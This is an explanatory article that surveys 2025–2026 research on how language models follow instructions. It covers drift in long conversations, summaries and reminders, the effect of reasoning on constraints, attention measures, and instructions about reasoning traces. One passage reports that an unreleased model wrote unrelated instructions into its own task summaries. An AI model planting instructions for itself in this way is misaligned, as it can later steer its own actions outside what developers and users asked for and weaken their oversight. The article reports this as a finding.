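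Robinette and colleagues also tried a method related to split-softmax that calculates attention to the instruction and to everything else separately, then mixes the two 60 to 40. It raised Gemma 2 27B's average from 46.4% to 83.1%, a relative gain that the paper's abstract reports as a 79% improvement. On Gemma 7B, the same method lowered the average to 41.0%, mainly because the model often avoided the question.

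### When earlier replies set a contrary pattern

A model learns to continue text before it learns to follow instructions. If its earlier replies in a conversation break an instruction, continuing their pattern conflicts with following it. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) measured how many such replies it takes before a model stops following the instruction.

In each test, a user tells the model how to answer every question in the conversation, for example with "USA". The researchers then insert between one and 50 questions with prewritten answers that break the instruction, in this example by saying "EU". They then ask a new question and check whether the model answers "USA" or "EU". Five of the tests use a fixed reply like this. In eight others the replies vary. For example, the instruction is to translate into Russian, but the earlier replies translate into French.

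The table shows results for six of the 13 models. "Followed" is how often the model followed the instruction, averaged over twelve conversation lengths, and "half" is the first number of contrary replies at which it did so no more than half the time.

| Model | Fixed reply: followed | Fixed reply: half | Varied replies: followed | Varied replies: half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | not within 50 | 70% | 22 |
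| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Each added turn also pushes the instruction further back, so in the longest conversations both the pattern of earlier replies and the distance from the instruction could affect the model's behavior. But distance can't explain why GPT-5.2 switched after a single contrary reply, because the instruction was still only a few lines away.

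The models' results with fixed replies did not correlate significantly with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, or IFBench, a test of instruction-following. Llama 3.3 70B did far better than much newer models, and Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for this. A shop can't assume that a model with higher benchmark scores will recover better from its own mistakes.

The content of the instruction mattered a great deal for some models. When the fixed reply clearly related to truth or values, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions that agreed with its training, such as saying "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", and 6% of those that conflicted with it. Its 49% average therefore partly reflects a mix of instructions it rarely stopped following and others it dropped almost immediately.

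Varied replies were probably easier to resist because they varied. The researchers tried a task in which the model had to read each question and label it "science" or "humanities", and the results resembled those for fixed replies. When the model had to write a few sentences of facts unrelated to the question, it resisted at least as well as in the other varied tasks. If this holds for customer service, then after ten replies a stock phrase such as "Is there anything else I can help with?" may be harder to stop than a chatty tone. The researchers ran these extra tests on only three models.

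Reasoning before the reply helped both models that the researchers tested with and without it. Hermes 4 70B rose from 2% to 68% with fixed replies and from 4% to 60% with varied ones. GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64% with fixed replies (the paper also gives the 17% figure as 10%) and from 57% to 92% with varied ones. But Hermes still fell to half after 31 contrary fixed replies and after 22 varied ones. It sometimes concluded correctly in its reasoning that it should follow the instruction, then gave the contrary answer.

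Asking the model whether it will follow the instruction is little use as a check. With fixed replies, models predicted that they would follow it 14.3% of the time but did so 26.8% of the time. Asking also changed how often some models followed the instruction afterward. The rate rose by 23 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and fell by 27 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This experiment is artificial, since a real user would normally object before the assistant had ignored her fifty times. Her silence could even suggest that she no longer cares about the rule. OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't treat silence that way, because the model's earlier messages have no authority by default. A careful assistant would start following the rule again or ask whether it still applies.

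### When a summary replaces the original text

Agents that work for hours can produce more text than fits in the context, so the software or the model may condense the earlier part into a summary. If the summary turns "refunds over 100 dollars go to a human" into "large refunds need care", the agent can no longer follow the exact rule. More attention to the start of the context won't help, because the 100-dollar limit is no longer in the context.

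Summaries don't have to cause drift. When Robinette and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, summarizing the conversation was the most effective method that changed only the prompt, with 79.3% compliance at 50 turns. But they restated the instruction after the summary instead of relying on the summary to preserve it. Their method shortened the context, removed the bad reply and put the exact instruction next to the new request, so the result doesn't show which of these changes helped most.

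A summary can also introduce instructions that nobody gave. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an unreleased model had written unrelated instructions into its own task summaries. Such an instruction is dangerous if the model acts on it later, when it may no longer have the original text to compare. The Model Spec ranks such text low, but this protects the task only if the model can still tell its own summary apart from the developer's and user's instructions. A developer who finds such a line should check whether it changed what the agent did afterwards, because it is a much smaller problem if it didn't.

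The obvious precaution is to keep standing instructions out of the text that gets summarized and add them back word for word. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that stores these instructions separately from the conversation and supplies them again at each turn. In its worked example, a user asks for every reply to begin with the letter r. The system and an ordinary model both comply in the first turn and fail in the fourth, but only the system complies in the tenth. One conversation is weak evidence that the method works, but it shows that a model can break a rule even when the rule is supplied again in that turn.

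A shop that has the full record of what the model received can tell the three causes apart fairly easily. It can first check whether the exact rule was still in the context when the assistant broke it. If it was, the shop can rerun the conversation in two versions, one with the earlier bad replies corrected and one with the rule repeated just before the last message. The version that restores compliance points to the cause, though both may help, and the shop would need several runs of each to rule out chance.

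### What reminders can do

In September 2026, Leins, Haase and colleagues compared different kinds of reminders in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, using four newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with symptoms of ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, half with strong symptoms and half with moderate ones. After every four turns, the same four models rated the latest messages on an 18-item symptom scale scored from 0 to 54.

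Some conversations had reminders at three fixed points. In others, a reminder came whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its first value. The reminder was either a two-sentence pointer to the system prompt or the full description of the student. In another version, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a short instruction about what had changed.

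| Reminder | Timing | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.6 | |
| Short pointer | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short pointer | After drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about what had changed | After drift | 18.9 | 87% |

All six groups started with average scores of 26 to 28, so newer models still drift a long way in this kind of role-play. No reminder stopped the drift completely. The last column covers only the period after the second rating, when reminders could begin to work. Without reminders, scores had fallen by roughly 8 of the eventual 20 points by then, so a first reminder after eight turns may come too late for a model that drifts this quickly.

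Waiting for signs of drift before sending a reminder had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. It also took more reminders, with the typical conversation receiving four full descriptions or five short pointers, compared with three on the fixed schedule. The reminder's content mattered more than its timing. The full description did somewhat better than the pointer, which had no significant effect on the students with moderate symptoms. For the shop, this suggests repeating the refund rule instead of writing "remember your instructions".

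The effects were also short-lived. On the fixed schedule, scores changed by less than one point on average between ratings when there was a reminder, and fell by about five points when there wasn't. Part of that difference comes from the steep fall at the start. The software kept each reminder in the model's context for only one reply, so it isn't surprising that the effect wore off. The effect might last longer if the reminder stayed in the context.

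The 87% figure needs more caution than the others. The model that wrote those instructions could see the ratings on the same 18 items that determined the final score, so it may have taught the student to display the listed symptoms rather than play the role more convincingly. This would matter less for a word limit, because the number of words is what the shop wants to control. More generally, playing a student with a given personality differs from following a rule about refunds, and the models that rated the conversations had also played the students. Leins and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Dongre and colleagues, in which drift levelled off in task-oriented conversations. They suggest that the goal may keep coming up in such conversations, as it would when a customer keeps asking about orders.

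Repeating an instruction is therefore most useful when the rule still applies, the original is far back, and the reminder gives the exact wording close to the new request. It is less useful when the model's earlier replies have consistently broken the rule. In experiments by Robinette and colleagues, models whose earlier replies had all broken the instruction did worse than models whose replies had followed it, even when every user message included the instruction. In such conversations, it makes sense to correct or remove the bad replies as well.

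A reminder can also reduce compliance. When the team gave Gemma 7B an explanation of its mistake, a corrected reply and the instruction together, its compliance with security and alignment rules fell from 60.7% to 44.0% in 10-turn conversations. Many of these rules banned certain words, and the corrections kept repeating those words. If the shop's assistant has promised "guaranteed delivery", quoting the phrase back to it may make the problem worse, at least with a small model.

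Automatic reminders also have to be updated when instructions change. If the employee lowers her limit for damaged items from 150 dollars to 80 but the software keeps inserting the old rule as a user message, the old rule becomes the most recent instruction at her level. A model that follows the Model Spec correctly could then go back to 150 dollars.

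## Does reasoning before the answer improve instruction-following?

Reasoning before the reply helped models work through long conditional procedures, and it helped GPT-5.2 return to an instruction that its earlier replies had broken. The results on ordinary writing constraints are less encouraging. In principle, reasoning should help a model notice more constraints and satisfy more of them. The shop's assistant can start its trace with "under 120 words, no delivery dates", which puts both rules right next to the reply, where a reminder works best. It can also draft a reply, count the words and cut some before the customer sees anything.

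### Asking models to think step by step

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested 15 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without a prompt telling them to reason step by step first. They scored only the final answer, on two benchmarks. IFEval, from 2023, has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. Code can check all 25 types of constraint. ComplexBench, from 2024, has 1,150 instructions whose constraints depend on one another. A reply may have to meet several constraints at once, carry out steps in order, or choose between tasks according to a condition, and these requirements can be nested. A reply that fails one constraint automatically fails any that depend on it. Code and an LLM judge score the replies.

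Reasoning lowered the IFEval score of all but one model, and the ComplexBench score of every model. The table shows the percentage of constraints that six of the models satisfied.

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
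| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |

Some of these losses are large, but the prompt to reason is an added instruction too and may have distracted the models from the others. Models trained to reason lost less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in thinking mode scored 90.2% on IFEval and 69.0% on ComplexBench, and DeepSeek R1 trailed DeepSeek V3 by 1.9 points on IFEval and 0.1 on ComplexBench. The researchers call these drops consistent, but Claude's 0.4-point drop on IFEval is about three of 834 constraints, too few to show that thinking did any harm.

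Li and colleagues also read all the IFEval samples and over 1,000 from ComplexBench to see where reasoning had changed the result. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON (a data format) or putting quotation marks around the whole reply, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned its content at length and then neglected a simple rule, such as a word limit, or when it added something seemingly helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

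It is hard to know how much the reasoning caused these changes. In one example, a user asks for a fashion company name in double angle brackets and asks the model to repeat the request first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated the request only when it reasoned, and the researchers count this as evidence that reasoning helps. But the model never mentions repeating the request in its reasoning trace, where it settles on the name "Cipher" before proposing "Thread" in the reply. Reasoning may have helped in some way that the trace doesn't show, or the reply with reasoning may have differed by chance.

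The team tried four remedies:

- Putting corrected examples in the prompt had mixed results, and cut Llama 3.1 70B's IFEval score from 77.3% to 44.5%.
- Having the model review its reasoning and reply, and revise them if necessary, worked well on IFEval, where it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 92.1%. On ComplexBench it made most models worse.
- Letting the model decide whether to reason helped every model on ComplexBench, although models often chose to reason when it brought no benefit.
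- Training a separate classifier for each model, to predict when reasoning would help, gave the most consistent gains.

Those gains are relative to the scores with reasoning, though. Using the classifier gave worse results than answering directly for ten of the 13 models with listed IFEval scores, and about the same results on ComplexBench. This comparison is rough because half the data went into training the classifiers. Someone who cared only about constraints like these could have turned reasoning off and done about as well. The review step looks better, since seven of the 13 models beat their direct answers on IFEval when they used it. But the models reviewed only replies that they had reasoned about, so the gain may come from the review rather than the reasoning.

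### Switching thinking on and off in the same model

A cleaner test keeps the prompt the same and turns the model's reasoning on or off. Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, can answer with or without reasoning first, using the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software turns reasoning off by starting the model's reply with an empty reasoning block, which the model has been trained to follow with a direct answer.

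*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3 and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models on IFEval, with thinking on and off. A reply passed only if it met every constraint in the prompt.

| Model | Passed, thinking off | Passed, thinking on | Failed only with thinking off | Failed only with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
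| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | 10.4% | 8.5% |

All five Qwen3 models did slightly worse with thinking, though no single drop is large enough to rule out chance. Three of the four Hunyuan models did slightly better, and the fourth didn't change. Although overall scores changed little, 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail in Qwen3, and up to 24% in Hunyuan. Some of those switches are probably noise, since almost any change to a model's input will flip a few results.

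The flips follow a pattern, however. Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 constraint types by how thinking affected them in Qwen3. Thinking mostly helped with five types, which the study labels Planning. These require the model to keep track of the whole reply: the number of words, the frequency of a letter, the number of highlighted sections or placeholders, and the layout of paragraphs with a prescribed first word. Thinking consistently hurt performance on nine types, labelled Precision, most of which can be broken by one stray character or word. They include all capitals, all lower case, no commas, quotation marks around the reply, an exact closing phrase and a word-for-word repeat of the request. The effect on the other eleven had no consistent direction.

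With results pooled across the Qwen3 models, thinking raised compliance by 5.3 percentage points for Planning and lowered it by 8.5 for Precision. The types were sorted by their Qwen3 results, which more or less guarantees such a split in those models. Hunyuan is the real test because the labels were fixed before its results came in. All four Hunyuan models gained on Planning, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and lost on Precision, by 5.3 to 9.6.

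An average over all constraints hides this because gains and losses offset each other, and the net change depends on the mix of constraints. With Qwen3's pooled figures, thinking would lower the score by 1.6 points on a test with equal numbers of Planning and Precision constraints, but raise it by about 1.9 points if three quarters were Planning. A developer therefore learns little from the average score unless the benchmark's constraints resemble the ones in the developer's prompt.

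The kinds of instruction that reasoning helps with may also differ between models. Li and colleagues found that reasoning helped models follow instructions about quotation marks but led them to break word limits, while in Qwen3 it had the opposite effects. The shop can't assume from these results that reasoning would help its assistant stay under 120 words.

Much of the loss on Precision comes from longer replies, which have more places for a stray comma. With thinking on, replies grew by 11 to 67 words on average, mostly because a few became very long. When paired replies were similar in length, the loss on Precision shrank from 8.5 points to about 2, while the gain on Planning hardly changed. That comparison leaves out the replies that thinking lengthened most, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss is due to length.

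Part of the loss may arise before the model has written any reasoning. Senthil Kumar tested this with activation patching on Precision constraints that failed only with thinking on. Each test copied the model's activations on the prompt from the run with thinking off into the run with thinking on, then let the model think and answer as usual. At least one such copy restored compliance in 52% of cases. For Planning constraints, copying in the opposite direction worked in only 31%. This fits the idea that the gains on Planning depend on what the model works out in its trace, while the losses on Precision come partly from turning thinking on, whatever the trace then contains. However, the two experiments repaired different kinds of failure, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

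### Differences between model families

*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by the FlagEval Team at BAAI, a Beijing research institute, suggests that the harm depends on the model. The team wrote 57 new prompts in the style of IFEval, so that models would not have seen them in training, and ran each prompt four times.

| Model | Without thinking, or with minimal thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
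| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 67.5% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.2% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal and high effort | 70.2% | 88.6% |

Each prompt counts for 1.8 points here, so the losses for Claude and DeepSeek R1 amount to two or three prompts. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 are much larger and harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5 also improved with each increase in reasoning effort, from minimal to high, which suggests that a company can train a model to use its reasoning to satisfy constraints.

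Thinking did less well in conversations over several turns. The team wrote 63 such conversations, some with rules much like the shop customer's, such as reminding the user of something whenever a certain phrase comes up. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 92.1% to 88.5% and Qwen3-235B's from 87.7% to 83.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed. In the DeepSeek and Qwen traces the team read, the models usually recalled the earlier rules but then failed to apply them in the reply.

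Even within one model, the effect of reasoning depends on the rule. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) studied agents that are supposed to read documents before they answer. More thinking made GPT-5 mini much less likely to skip the documents. But it made Gemini 2.5 Flash answer more often without opening any, even though thinking had raised that model's score on the FlagEval prompts by 13 points.

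Tests from late 2026 are scarcer, and most concern open models. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave twelve sizes of Qwen model conflicting instructions. When the prompt included a ranking of the instructions, thinking helped nine of the twelve follow it, by up to 26 points. When the only clue was that one instruction was in the system message, thinking helped some sizes and hurt others. So thinking seems to help a model apply a stated ranking, but not work out that a developer's message outranks a user's. The runs with and without thinking also used different sampling settings, which may explain some of the change. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested character-level tasks. Qwen3.6-27B did worse with thinking when given one example, and thinking made almost no difference for Gemma 4 31B on the four tasks it had nearly mastered.

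Comparing answers with and without thinking is sometimes impossible for the newest commercial models. Claude Opus 5.5 adjusts how much it thinks, and *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) notes that users can't turn this off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that even with thinking switched off, some of six models kept reasoning visibly in their replies, especially when the question was open-ended. If that happens on writing tasks, on/off tests understate the effect of thinking.

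Frontier models may also have less to gain from reasoning. In *LIFT* (2026), frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 score near the maximum on document structure and emoji counts. Their scores differ more on tables, lists and letter case, and letter case is among the instructions that Qwen3 followed less well with thinking.

A developer who can check replies with code can start at the lowest effort setting and raise it only after a failed check. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that this method did at least as well as always using the highest effort. The eight models it tested often solved more tasks at higher effort, but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. The tasks were in mathematics, science and programming, but the same method would suit the shop's word limit.

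### When constraints interfere with the task

Constraints can also get in the way of the thinking. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured how often a model still solves a task after they add constraints that should cost it nothing. They first collected tasks in mathematics, programming and question answering that the model got right. They then derived five constraints from each correct answer, one each for length, keywords, style, method and structure. For example, if the answer had 20 sentences, the new prompt might ask for at least 18. The model had already satisfied all five without being told to. The team calls the share of tasks that it still solves the SustainScore:

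SustainScore = (tasks solved with and without the constraints) / (tasks solved without them).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score of the 21 models, 91.4%, and Qwen3-32B scored 81.1%. GPT-4.1 mini kept 94.3% of its correct answers in mathematics but only 50.8% in programming. In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up the crabs that three people own while following constraints on length, style and method. It wrote each step under a separate heading and found the right three numbers, but then added 40, 36 and 46 to get 86 instead of 122.

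Other failures are less serious than they look. A programming task asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a function with a given name, and one of the added constraints required the word "close" in the name of a function or variable. The model renamed the function, so the test could no longer find it, even though the logic was right. This was still a mistake, because the model could have followed both instructions by putting "close" in a variable name, but it wasn't a failure to reason.

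The method also overstates the effect of constraints. Qi and colleagues kept only the tasks that a model had solved once, and the model would fail some of these on a second attempt even without constraints. To check this, they reworded mathematics problems at greater length without adding constraints. Six models lost an average of 5.4% of their correct answers, compared with 10.6% when constraints were added. The researchers call the 5.4% loss negligible, but it is about half the loss with constraints.

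The other half is still unexplained. Telling the models to put the correct solution first didn't remove it, and neither did telling them to think before writing an answer that met the constraints, which lowered GLM-Z1-32B's score from 89.9% to 77.9%. When a solution had to include up to 16 keywords, models used them over 94% of the time but kept only 84% of their correct answers. Measuring only compliance would have counted many of the wrong answers as successes. The shop therefore has reason to check that refunds are still correct after it adds a rule about tone.

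### Two measures of constraint attention

Both groups looked for an explanation in the model's attention. If aⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and C is the set of tokens that state the constraints, then the constraints' share of the attention is the sum of aⱼ over C. Li and colleagues divide this by the number of constraint tokens:

constraint attention = (1/|C|) × Σ aⱼ, summed over the tokens j in C.

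The researchers average the model's attention to the constraints over its attention heads, its layers and the tokens of the answer. In most cases, this average was lower when the model had reasoned first. It fell furthest where reasoning had made the model satisfy fewer constraints, though the main figures for this come from a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers conclude that reasoning draws attention away from the constraints.

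Qi and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In seven models working on mathematics, failed attempts paid more attention to the constraints than successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end of the answer. Their measure starts from T, the smallest set of tokens that together hold half of the attention. It compares the constraints' share of T with their share of the whole context, which has N tokens:

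score = (|T ∩ C| / |T|) / (|C| / N).

A score of 1 means that the constraints appear among the most attended tokens as often as their length would predict.

The two measures can move in opposite directions on the same data, because only the second corrects for the length of the context. Attention weights add up to 1, so a long trace leaves less weight for every other token, even if the model treats the constraints as before. For example, if the constraints take up 20 tokens and the trace lengthens the context from 200 tokens to 800, the constraints fall from 10% of the context to 2.5%.

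| | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints' share of the context | 10% | 2.5% |
| Constraints' share of all attention | 10% | 5% |
| Constraints' share of the most attended tokens | 10% | 5% |
| Average weight per constraint token (Li and colleagues) | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Score corrected for length (Qi and colleagues) | 1 | 2 |

By the first measure, the model's attention to the constraints has halved, but by the second it has doubled. Some of the drop that Li and colleagues report is therefore probably due to how the measure is calculated. Length is a weaker explanation for the larger drop in the failed cases, since they found little connection between the length of the reasoning and compliance. The correction can also inflate the scores of longer answers, because the score rises with length even if the model attends to a fixed number of constraint tokens.

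The studies also define failure differently. Li and colleagues count a broken constraint in a writing task as a failure, while Qi and colleagues count a wrong answer to a math problem, even if the model satisfied every constraint. Both findings can be right if models break constraints when they attend to them too little and make mistakes on the problem when they attend to them too much. The side effects of split-softmax fit this account, since extra attention to the prompt lowered Llama 2 70B's accuracy on other questions. But neither of the newer studies changed attention experimentally, so models might attend to the constraints more because they are already having difficulty.

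Attention is a poor check on whether a model used an instruction. A low value may only mean that the trace was long, and a high value may accompany a wrong answer. A model can also hold the relevant information without acting on it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) examined questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the car has to come too. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a simple classifier could detect the requirement in the model's internal state with 88% accuracy. But copying in the state from a prompt that stated the requirement hardly changed the answer, though the same operation had a strong effect on Qwen3-14B. Detecting the requirement inside GPT-OSS-20B therefore did not show that it influenced the answer.

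## Do models obey instructions about the reasoning itself?

A developer can give a model instructions about its reasoning as well as its reply. A model told to reason only in French breaks that instruction if it reasons in English, even if its reply is in perfect French. If the instruction were to reply only in French, the model could reason in English and still follow it.

The shop might want the second kind of instruction for several reasons. If the model reasoned in French, French-speaking staff could read the trace when a refund goes wrong. A limit on the trace's length would make replies cheaper and faster. If the model reasoned in a fixed format, such as JSON with one field for the refund and another for the refund limit, code could check that it had compared the right numbers. A length limit could help with any model, but the language and format instructions are useful only if the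 shop can see the trace, and OpenAI shows developers at most a summary.

### The ReasonIF test

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow such instructions. They attached one instruction about the reasoning to each of 300 questions from five existing tests, which ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They tested six open models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek R1, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate R1, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B. They left out Claude and OpenAI's o-series because those models' reasoning traces weren't available.

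Their instruction-following score (IFS) is a compliance rate:

IFS = (1/n) × Σ g(xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the n questions.

Here xᵢ is the instruction, yᵢ is the model's output, and g is 1 if the output follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. A language-identification program computes g for instructions about language, and simple code computes it for the rest.

The researchers ran every question twice, applying the instruction once to the trace and once to reasoning the model had to write out in its response. On average, the models complied in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of responses. Qwen3-235B had the highest score for responses, 78.7%, but scored only 25.0% for traces. No model met the JSON or capital-letters instruction in any trace, although GPT-OSS-120B met the JSON instruction in 75% of its responses.

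Part of this gap may arise because a model has to obey the instruction in its trace while it is still solving the problem. By the time it writes out its reasoning in the response, it has usually solved the problem and only has to present the solution.

A model might also be unable to identify which part of its output counts as reasoning. Kwon and colleagues tested this with three models by naming the tags that enclose the reasoning, but doing so made no significant difference.

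### How much compliance is accidental?

Some traces satisfy an instruction by accident. Models also differ so much in how long they reason that a fixed limit of 80 words might be easy for one and impossible for another. The researchers therefore set each model's word limit so that only 20% of its traces would fall under it without the instruction. A model unaffected by the limit will still score about 20%, so only a higher score suggests that the instruction had an effect.

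The paper's main text describes a separate limit for each model, but according to its appendix, every limit came from GPT-OSS-120B, which typically wrote the shortest traces. The 20% baseline therefore holds only for that model, and wordier models would score lower if they ignored the limit.

The table estimates what a model would score on each type of instruction if it ignored the instruction and always reasoned in English.

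| Instruction about the reasoning | Questions | Score if ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Use only a given language | 52 | 27% |
| Stay under a word limit | 53 | 20% or less |
| End with an exact disclaimer | 49 | 0% |
| Use JSON | 47 | 0% |
| Use only capital letters | 43 | 0% |
| Use no commas | 56 | close to 0% |

Of the 52 language instructions, 14 ask for English, so a model that ignored them all and reasoned in English would still score about 27%. All six models scored above that, and DeepSeek R1 followed every language instruction. Over the whole test, a model that ignored every instruction would score between 5% and 8%. The average was 15.6%, so the instructions had some effect, but GPT-OSS-20B's 11% is barely distinguishable from ignoring them.

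### Harder questions

Models followed instructions less often on the tests where they got fewer answers right. Across the five sources of questions, the correlation between accuracy and compliance in the trace averaged 0.784, ranging from 0.387 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.991 for GPT-OSS-20B. Harder questions also lead to longer traces, which could explain part of the correlation. After the researchers adjusted for length, it stayed close to 0.99 for GPT-OSS-20B but fell from 0.863 to 0.335 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.387 to 0.101 for DeepSeek R1. Each correlation uses only five points, so the direction is more believable than the exact values.

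Compliance probably falls on harder questions in the response as well as in the trace. Qwen3-235B's compliance was 69.8 points higher in the response than in the trace on the easiest arithmetic, but only 26.2 points higher on the AIME competition problems. Since its compliance in the trace was also lower on harder questions, its compliance in the response must have fallen by more than 43.6 points.

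### Asking for a set first sentence

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, tried an even simpler instruction. They gave open reasoning models 198 science questions and told them to begin their thinking with "I am a large language model". They counted a trace as a success if the sentence appeared in its first 100 words.

Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small succeeded more than half the time, and only by a small margin. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote the sentence in about 90% of cases, but mostly at the end of its trace. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to put it at the start of the response instead, and Qwen3-1.7B hardly ever wrote it. The sentence has nothing to do with science, so the researchers also tried one about checking that the model had understood the question. The models had the same trouble with it.

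Most of these models evidently processed the instruction, since they carried it out, but in the wrong place. This failure matters more to the shop than stray commas, because an instruction such as "begin your reasoning by listing the rules that apply" would require the model to put particular content at a particular point in the trace.

### Second attempts and fine-tuning

Kwon and colleagues tried two ways to improve compliance. The first was to tell a model that its trace had broken the instruction, show it the old trace and let it answer again. This raised the average score by 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%.

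Even that gain is partly an artefact, because only failed questions got a second attempt, so the score could only go up. If a model had a 15.6% chance of complying on every attempt, a second attempt would add about 13 points without any feedback. Chance contributed less than that, because retrying doesn't help with instructions that a model never follows. The gains were largest for the word limit, and the researchers note that models often wrote shorter traces the second time because they were reasoning about the earlier conversation instead of the question.

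The second method was reasoning instruction fine-tuning, or further training on examples whose traces follow the instruction. The researchers collected traces from GPT-OSS-20B and rewrote them to comply. They used code to change the letters, commas, format and disclaimers, and GPT-4o to change the language and length. After training on 238 examples, the model's score rose from 0.11 to 0.27. Compliance rose from zero to 35% for capital letters, to 14% for the disclaimer and to 9% for JSON, but fell for the word limit. Accuracy also fell, from 77% to 73%. With another 715 examples, the overall score reached 0.44 and compliance with the word limit reached 38%, but accuracy dropped to 68%.

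### Tests from 2026

The closest follow-up, *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026), scored the traces and responses of six small Qwen3 and Phi-4 models on IFEval's constraints. Before any training, the models satisfied 34% to 42% of the constraints in the trace and 58% to 92% in the response. The trace scores look better than those in ReasonIF, but a long trace automatically satisfies some IFEval constraints, such as a minimum length.

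They then trained the models on 1,000 arithmetic problems with rewritten traces. The training instructions covered format, style (such as reasoning in the voice of Albert Einstein) and type of reasoning, and none of these instructions appeared in the tests. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| | Constraints met in the trace | Constraints met in the response | Mathematics problems solved |
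|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.3% | 87.0% | 41.0% |
| After training on traces | 76.3% | 47.5% | 16.6% |
| Separate training for trace and response | 76.3% | 86.2% | 22.9% |

In the last row, the software used one small set of added weights while the model wrote its trace and switched to another for the response. This restored the model's compliance in the response but not its ability to solve problems. The training helped Phi-4 14B much less, raising its compliance in the trace from 41.6% to 46.6%.

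*Thinking Inertia* tests more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on an instruction not to reason at all. The researchers switched thinking off or set it to its minimum, and told the models to give the final answer directly. Visible reasoning still appeared in 0.1% of replies to yes-or-no questions, 5.4% of those to multiple-choice questions and 62.0% of those to open-ended mathematics questions. On the open-ended questions, accuracy was about 15 points lower than without the instruction. These figures cover only text in the reply, not a separate reasoning trace, so they don't show whether newer models would do better on ReasonIF. They suggest that models are more likely to obey an instruction about reasoning when they don't need the reasoning.

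### Unable or untrained?

Models may fail to follow instructions about their reasoning because they can't control their traces, or because nobody has trained them to. Kwon and colleagues favour the second explanation. Companies train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers and pay little attention to what the trace looks like. For example, *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter model with a format reward that checks only whether the reasoning and the answer are inside the right tags. A model trained this way gains nothing by reasoning in French or in capitals. The trillion-parameter model's traces also kept growing during training, even on questions it answered correctly at the first attempt.

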